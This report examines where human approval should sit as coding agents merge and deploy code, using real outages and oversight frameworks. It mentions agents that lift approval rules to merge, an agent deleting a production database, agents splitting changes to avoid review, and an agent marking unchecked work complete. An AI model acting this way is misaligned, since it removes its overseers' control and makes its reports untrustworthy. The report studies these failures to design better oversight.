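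None of these accounts isolates the effect of removing a person who starts production deployments. They mostly concern approval before a merge, and the companies changed their tools, models and tests at the same time. At Intercom, a merged change reaches production in 12 minutes on average, so the merge is in practice the last good chance for a person to decide whether to release it. Vercel's platform deploys merged changes to production by default. Vercel says that its agent merges low-risk changes, but it also says that engineers now merge when their work is finished instead of waiting for a reviewer. If an engineer still does the merging, a person still starts the release, and Vercel has only removed the second person.

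### Approvals that companies kept or added

Some companies have moved towards more human control. The best-known example is disputed, because Amazon denied 2026 press reports that it had new sign-off rules for engineers who use AI tools. There is better evidence that Amazon's cloud division made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage.

Companies that have loosened approval keep exceptions. According to Clinton, Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. On the Claude Code team, some files always need a person's approval. RADAR excludes code covered by US financial-reporting law and any code Meta publishes as open source.

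Vercel's July updates included "Deployment Policies", a setting that lets customers restrict which sources can create deployments (Vercel, 2026). Customers might use it to stop agents from deploying, but its existence doesn't show how many do.

Honeycomb has deliberately kept human approval, although it followed Intercom in trying to double its output. Before an AI system approves anything, Honeycomb wants written rules that the system can check, access to the same background information as a human reviewer, fast tests, and monitoring that links a live fault to the change that caused it. It also wants a way for engineers to stay aware of changes they no longer review. Honeycomb argues that without these, a company could automatically approve 19% of its changes, as Intercom does, and merely be rubber-stamping them.

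Honeycomb's AI reviewer has also made a confident mistake. It reported a serious "race condition", a fault that depends on the order in which two operations finish. An engineer, Ian Wilkes, replied that the report was false because that part of the program stored only directory names. The company says that without his knowledge of the code, the team would have made unnecessary defensive changes.

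## Where to put the human decision

A person can step in at six points, from an agent's first command to the deletion of a single table in a live database. Earlier decisions can prevent more harm, but they come up more often and the person sees less of the finished change.

| Where the person decides | What they can see | Harm possible before the decision | How often it comes up | How it can be missed |
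|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent command | One command, without the finished change | Very little, if the agent really stops for every risky command | Many times an hour | People approve out of habit or grant standing permission |
| The merge | The changed code, the tests and any review comments | Anything the agent's own credentials allow, such as deleting data | Once per change | An agent uses a person's login, or an administrator lifts the rule |
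| Entry to the test system | A built version that nobody has tried yet | The same as at the merge | Once per change or batch | The test system shares data or credentials with production |
| Production deployment | The exact version, its test results and its behaviour in staging | Direct damage to production, but none from the new code | From a few times a week to hundreds of times a day | The change takes a route that avoids the pipeline |
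| Exposure to users | The feature running on the live system, perhaps with results from employees | Damage from installing the code, such as a faulty database change | Once per feature, or at each wider stage | A program switches the flag, or the code ignores it |
| A single irreversible operation | The exact target and effect, such as the number of rows to delete | Any harm that the team can reverse, including an outage | Rarely | A script hides the operation, or someone wrongly thinks it is reversible |

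Before deployment, most of the danger comes from the agent's credentials. An agent without access to production can do little harm to customers until someone deploys its code, so the team can let software make most of the decisions at the first three positions.

Requiring a human decision before a build enters the test system is rarely useful, because a bad build there breaks only a copy of the production system. The exception is a test system that holds real customer data or sends real emails.

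If a feature is behind a flag, the best single place for a human decision is usually when the flag is about to be turned on for users. Employees have tried the feature on the live system by then, so the person can look at results instead of predicting them. The person also has to decide less often, since one feature may take twenty deployments. However, deploying the code can do damage even while the flag is off, for example by changing the structure of the database.

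Developers seem to prefer a few well-timed decisions. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. The survey is small, covers agents' work in progress rather than releases, and doesn't show that people catch more faults at milestones.

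### Routes that avoid the code pipeline

A rule about code deployments covers only changes to the program. A customer's experience also depends on the program's settings, data and servers, and on any AI model it uses, all of which can change without a deployment. None of the Cloudflare, Amazon and Microsoft outages of October and November 2025 began with a release of new code. Coding agents did not cause these outages, but an agent with enough access could make similar changes.

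**Configuration.** On 18 November, engineers at Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of tables they could already use indirectly. According to Cloudflare (2025), a program queried this database every five minutes to build a configuration file for detecting bots. After the change, the program received duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics of web traffic, and the software on Cloudflare's network could accept up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

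Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but it sent each new configuration file to its whole network at once. Some files came from the updated part of the database and some from the rest, so the network kept failing and recovering. This pattern led staff to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the failures began.

Human approval would probably not have helped. A person reviewing the permission change would have seen a tidy-up that gave nobody new access, and a person approving every configuration file would have received 288 requests a day. A program that compared each file with the limit could have rejected the bad one immediately.

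According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company already released software in stages, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback. Configuration changes skipped these stages and spread worldwide in seconds. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended its automated release process to configuration instead of having a person start each change. The new system releases configuration gradually, monitors the effects and reverses bad changes.

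Microsoft's outage on 29 October shows that staged configuration changes can fail too. Azure Front Door delivers other companies' websites using settings that those companies choose. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a sequence of changes across two versions of Microsoft's control software produced settings that its servers couldn't handle. The settings passed the health check at every stage because the servers crashed only later, during a delayed clean-up. By then, the system had saved the bad settings as its "last known good" copy, which it would use for a rollback.

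InfoQ (2025) reported that the disruption affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. Customers expect changes to their settings to take effect worldwide within five to ten minutes, so a person could hardly examine each one. Microsoft now processes new settings immediately, so that a fault shows up within ten seconds at each stage. It also slowed the rollout to about 45 minutes while it built further safeguards.

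**Feature flags.** On 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage while trying to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. It changed a control flag across its whole network at once, and for about 25 minutes it failed to serve 28% of the applications that rely on it. If a team requires a person to start code deployments but lets agents switch flags, an agent could still cause an outage this way.

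**Infrastructure definitions.** Many companies describe their servers, networks, databases and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates or changes the real systems to match. If the tool runs automatically after a merge, an agent can open a network or delete a database by getting a change to one of these files merged.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examines 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure-as-code files in public repositories. Agents' contributions rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of the changes broadened permissions. About a quarter of agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, but this estimate is tentative because the researchers had few confirmed cases with which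 to test their labels.

In the same data, the estimated share of possibly destructive changes was lower for agents than for people, so these figures don't show that agents are more dangerous. About 72% of the agents' pull requests came from accounts other than their own, mostly developers', and only traces in the commits showed that an agent had taken part. A rule that applied only to agents' own accounts would have missed these pull requests.

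Amazon's outage on 19 and 20 October came from automation that was already running, not from a new release. Its DynamoDB database service depends on hundreds of thousands of address records, which tell other computers where to connect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how three copies of a program update these records from a series of plans. One copy fell behind while applying an old plan. It had checked that its plan was the newest only at the start, so it overwrote a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old plan, which left the record for the service's main address empty. The automation could not repair the record, so staff repaired it by hand.

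No one had a release to approve that night. The last relevant human decision was to let the automation run, and the same would be true of an agent that a team schedules to adjust production every few minutes. Whoever approves such an agent has to consider everything it may do later. The fencing technique described earlier, which checks a request at the moment it takes effect, would have made Amazon's program safer.

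Even a timer can start a production change. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident in September 2026 that began when a temporary hold on operating-system updates expired. Many paused updates resumed at about the same time and overloaded a control system, which disrupted networking services in more than 30 regions for nearly six hours. Microsoft is changing its process so that paused updates resume in stages. A team that freezes releases for a holiday sale should likewise decide in advance how to restart them.

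**Database commands, prompts and models.** The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database without deploying anything, and an agent could change prices or customer records the same way. Products that use AI can also change through their prompts and models. If the shop has a chat assistant that answers questions about delivery, an agent that edits the assistant's instructions could make it promise free delivery to the islands. Switching to a new model could have the same effect, even if nobody had edited the code or the instructions.

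A team can find these routes by listing everything that affects what customers see or what the company stores, then recording which people, agents and programs can change each item. It may then send some changes through the code pipeline, roll others out gradually, and remove the agents' access to the rest.

### What a human decision is worth

A team can't afford to have a person examine every change on every route. A simple rule is to require one when

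*p* × *c* × *L* > the cost of review and delay

Here *p* is the chance that a change that passes the automatic checks is harmful, *c* is the chance that the person catches the harm, and *L* is the loss the company cannot undo. *L* excludes anything a rollback, backup or refund would fix.

Suppose *p* is 0.5% and *c* is 30%. If the possible loss is $1,000,000, the decision is worth 0.005 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $1,500, which pays for 15 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If the possible loss is $2,000, the decision is worth $3, which pays for less than two minutes.

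| Loss that cannot be undone | Value of the decision if *c* is 30% | Value if *c* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $3 | $0.50 |
| $40,000 | $60 | $10 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,500 | $250 |

The last column uses roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command late in a session. If a review costs $60, including the delay, an attentive approver is worth having for losses above $40,000, but a tired one only for losses above $240,000.

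The value of *c* also depends on where the person decides. The shop owner might be unlikely to find a wrong delivery charge in the code at the merge, but likely to notice it in a list of sample orders before exposure. Moving the decision to that later point could therefore help more than adding a second reviewer at the merge.

Delay can cost more than the review itself. If a broken checkout loses $500 in orders an hour, waiting two hours for someone to approve the fix costs $1,000. Cloudflare found that its access controls had kept staff from tools they needed during two outages. It has since created backup ways to authorise work on 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 employees.

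Each extra approval may also make the approver less attentive to the others. Suppose she handles one payment release a day, with $1,000,000 at stake, and catches 30% of faults. Her company then asks her to approve 40 minor changes a day as well, each with $2,000 at stake, and her catch rate falls to 15% for everything. With a fault rate of 0.005, the new approvals prevent an expected loss of 40 × 0.005 × 0.15 × $2,000 = $60 a day. But her decision on the payment release now prevents an expected loss of only $750 a day instead of $1,500, so the company is worse off by $690 a day, before counting the cost of her time.

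### When nobody knows the probability

The rule uses only the average value of *p*, so a team unsure of *p* can average over its possible values. But an unlikely value may account for most of the average. Suppose a team switches its agent to a new model. The team is 99% confident that *p* is 0.1%, but it thinks there is a 1% chance that the model mishandles the payment system in a way the tests don't cover, which would make *p* 50%. The average is about 0.6%, and about five-sixths of it comes from the unlikely case.

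With $1,000,000 at stake and a 30% catch rate, this average justifies spending about $1,800 on review. If the team had put the chance of a misunderstanding at 0.1% instead of 1%, the figure would be $450. The team's past releases can't show which guess is better, because they came from the old model. Until the team has a record of releases from the new model, a limit on the possible loss is more dependable than a precise estimate of *p*.

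The estimate is also unreliable against an attacker, because a rate of accidental faults does not apply to someone who can keep revising a harmful change until it passes the checks. The attacker can also make the change look low-risk, write a reassuring description to lower *c*, and choose the target where *L* is largest.

An agent with no hostile purpose may still shape its changes to get them approved. If large changes wait for a person and small ones don't, an agent told to finish quickly has a reason to split its work. Each part may then look safe even though the combination is not. Intercom uses the same incentive to encourage its engineers to submit small changes.

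Random checks are harder to avoid because they don't depend on what a change looks like, but they catch little on their own. Suppose a person reviews a random 10% of the exempt changes and notices 30% of the harmful ones they review. If an attack consists of five harmful exempt changes, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The team therefore also needs limits that apply regardless of the estimate, such as denying every agent permission to delete backups.

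### Graduated oversight

Some researchers have tried to set the amount of human control by formal rules. Kang's *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (June 2026) presents a framework for banks and other regulated companies. It classifies tasks by whether they affect a function that a regulator requires humans to oversee, how directly they affect customers, whether the company can reverse them, and how sensitive the data is.

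Kang illustrates the three tiers with a fictional bank. A change to the loan-approval threshold requires a person to approve the agent's approach before it writes any code, and later to approve the deployment. A change to the money-transfer screen in the bank's app requires a person to approve only the deployment. A new field in an internal log requires no human approval, and software monitors the result. Kang assumes that 60–80% of tasks would fall into this automatic tier.

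The classification algorithm, as written, contradicts the framework's aims in two places. It checks reversibility only for tasks that affect customers indirectly. Irreversibly deleting an internal table would therefore go to the automatic tier, unless a regulated function depended on the table, while correcting a spelling mistake in the bank's app would need a person. Kang also wants uncertain cases to go to the strictest tier, but the algorithm assigns customer-facing tasks to the middle tier before it checks for uncertainty.

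A type of task can move to a lighter tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, provided people have rejected fewer than 5% of the agent's proposals and the compliance staff agree. Twenty is a small sample, because even if 14% of deployments were faulty, a run of 20 clean ones would occur about one time in 20.

No company has tested the framework in production. Kang estimates that it would preserve 84–97% of the speed of agents working without such controls, but bases this on assumed numbers, not measurements. Kang acknowledges that a confident but wrong label could defeat the framework.

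Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, base an agent's freedom on evidence about its work. They propose five levels, from level 0, where the agent only suggests code, to level 4, "unattended delivery", where it merges and deploys within a policy that people set and audit. To grant level 4, a team would need a signed record of each package's origin, independent tests of whether the agent completes its tasks, and a log the team can replay. The agent would lose the level automatically if its results got worse. Each level applies to one class of task, so an agent could deploy documentation by itself while a person still approved its payment code.

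Khan and Kumar's pilot suggests that agents aren't ready for the upper levels. They studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. An estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after its last edit. The agent marked 322 items as complete after editing, 58% of them without a check in between. The prototype could not detect checks that the developer made outside the agent, so people may have verified more than this. But it also counted failed checks as proof.

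The pilot measured the problem but did not test the levels, and Khan and Kumar have not yet built the part of the system that would enforce them. So the best evidence for graduated control still comes from companies such as Vercel and Meta, whose simpler schemes mostly cover merges.

Hedwig, the tool that Shukla and colleagues built after their survey, uses a developer's past decisions to adjust when it checks in with them. In a small test with invented approval histories, it stopped at all four changes that a cautious developer would have wanted to see, plus two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, stopped at two of the four. The test was run only once, and another AI model determined which stops were necessary.

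Because Hedwig learns from approvals, a developer who approves requests without reading them would train it to ask less often. The test did not cover this weakness. Shukla and colleagues also note that the tool does not yet consider whether a change is reversible.

### The case for one uniform rule

A company that requires a person to start every production change does not have to classify changes by risk, which protects it against labeling a dangerous change as safe. Cloudflare's permission change brought down much of its network, although most schemes would probably have rated it low-risk because it was internal, easy to reverse and gave nobody new access. Requiring a person to start it would only have ensured that somebody approved it, and that person might also have thought it harmless.

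A second argument is that exceptions spread, because a team that has made one finds the next easier to justify. Meta has loosened its risk limit for some automated sources, and agents at Bashi AI repeatedly lifted the approval rule so that they could merge changes. Each exception may have seemed reasonable at the time.

Microsoft's other outage in October 2025 began when engineers bypassed safeguards that had blocked a faulty customer setting from spreading. They were cleaning up the blocked data by hand on 9 October, and the setting reached more servers. The outage affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Tiwari and colleagues report that clean-up work must now go through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

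A uniform rule is also easier to audit, because any production change without a person's approval is a violation. Under a risk-based policy, the auditor has to decide whether the change was given the right risk label, which may require understanding the code.

The main argument against requiring a person to start every release is that so many decisions overload approvers or lead to larger releases. When approvers stop checking releases, they create unofficial exceptions, which are harder to manage than official ones because nobody records them.

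A uniform rule therefore suits a company with a few releases a week, and it suits irreversible operations almost everywhere because they are rare. A company with hundreds of routine changes a day has more reason to classify them. It can limit the damage from wrong labels by making human approval the default and exempting only a short list of changes, defined by what they can technically affect. An AI system's label could then add a review but never remove one. Anthropic draws one such boundary around whole codebases, which is cruder than judging each change but leaves less room for error.

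Each exemption should have an owner and an end date. When the exemption expires, changes should go back to human approval. If changes instead stop until someone lifts the restriction, the team may face the same rush Microsoft faced when its hold on updates ended.

### A text edit, a payment change and a table deletion

Suppose the shop's agent wants to correct a sentence on the delivery page, change how the checkout calculates charges, and delete an old table from the production database. The table below applies four rules to these changes. It assumes that each change has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, with a possible loss of $2,000 for the first and $1,000,000 for each of the others. It also assumes that the approver catches 30% of faults in the first two changes but 80% in the deletion, because a request to delete a named table is easier to judge than code.

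| Rule | Text edit | Payment change | Table deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person starts every code deployment | A person approves it | A person approves it | Nobody approves it if the agent runs the command directly |
| A person approves only irreversible operations | Nobody approves it | Nobody approves it, although some losses may be permanent | A person approves it |
| Kang's algorithm | A person approves the deployment | A person approves the deployment, and also the design if a regulator requires oversight | Nobody approves it if the table is internal and no regulated function depends on it |
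| *p* × *c* × *L* | Worth $3 of review | Worth $1,500 | Worth $4,000 |

The shop can let the agent merge and deploy the text edit after automatic checks, as long as the new wording makes no promise. "Orders usually arrive in three days" and "Delivery is free to all addresses" are both text, but the second affects what the shop can charge. The exemption should therefore exclude pages that state prices or terms, even for one-word changes.

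The owner should decide on the payment change at exposure. The agent can deploy the new calculation with its flag off, and the owner can compare sample orders with the carrier's invoice, as described earlier, before she turns the flag on. If she can't separate exposure from deployment, she should make the same comparison before deployment. Either way, the agent must not have permission to switch the flag.

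Deleting a database table needs its own human decision, because the agent could do it without deploying anything. The approval request should show the address of the database, the number of rows, when a program last used the table, and whether someone has tested the backup. If the deletion is part of a larger release, the pipeline should separate it and ask for a second approval, since the person approving the release might not notice one destructive line among hundreds.

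The shop can also make the deletion less dangerous. The agent first renames the table, which causes any program that still depends on it to fail, but the team can undo the renaming in seconds. The team then waits a month, which should include a run of the monthly accounts. If nothing has failed by then, a person approves the permanent deletion.
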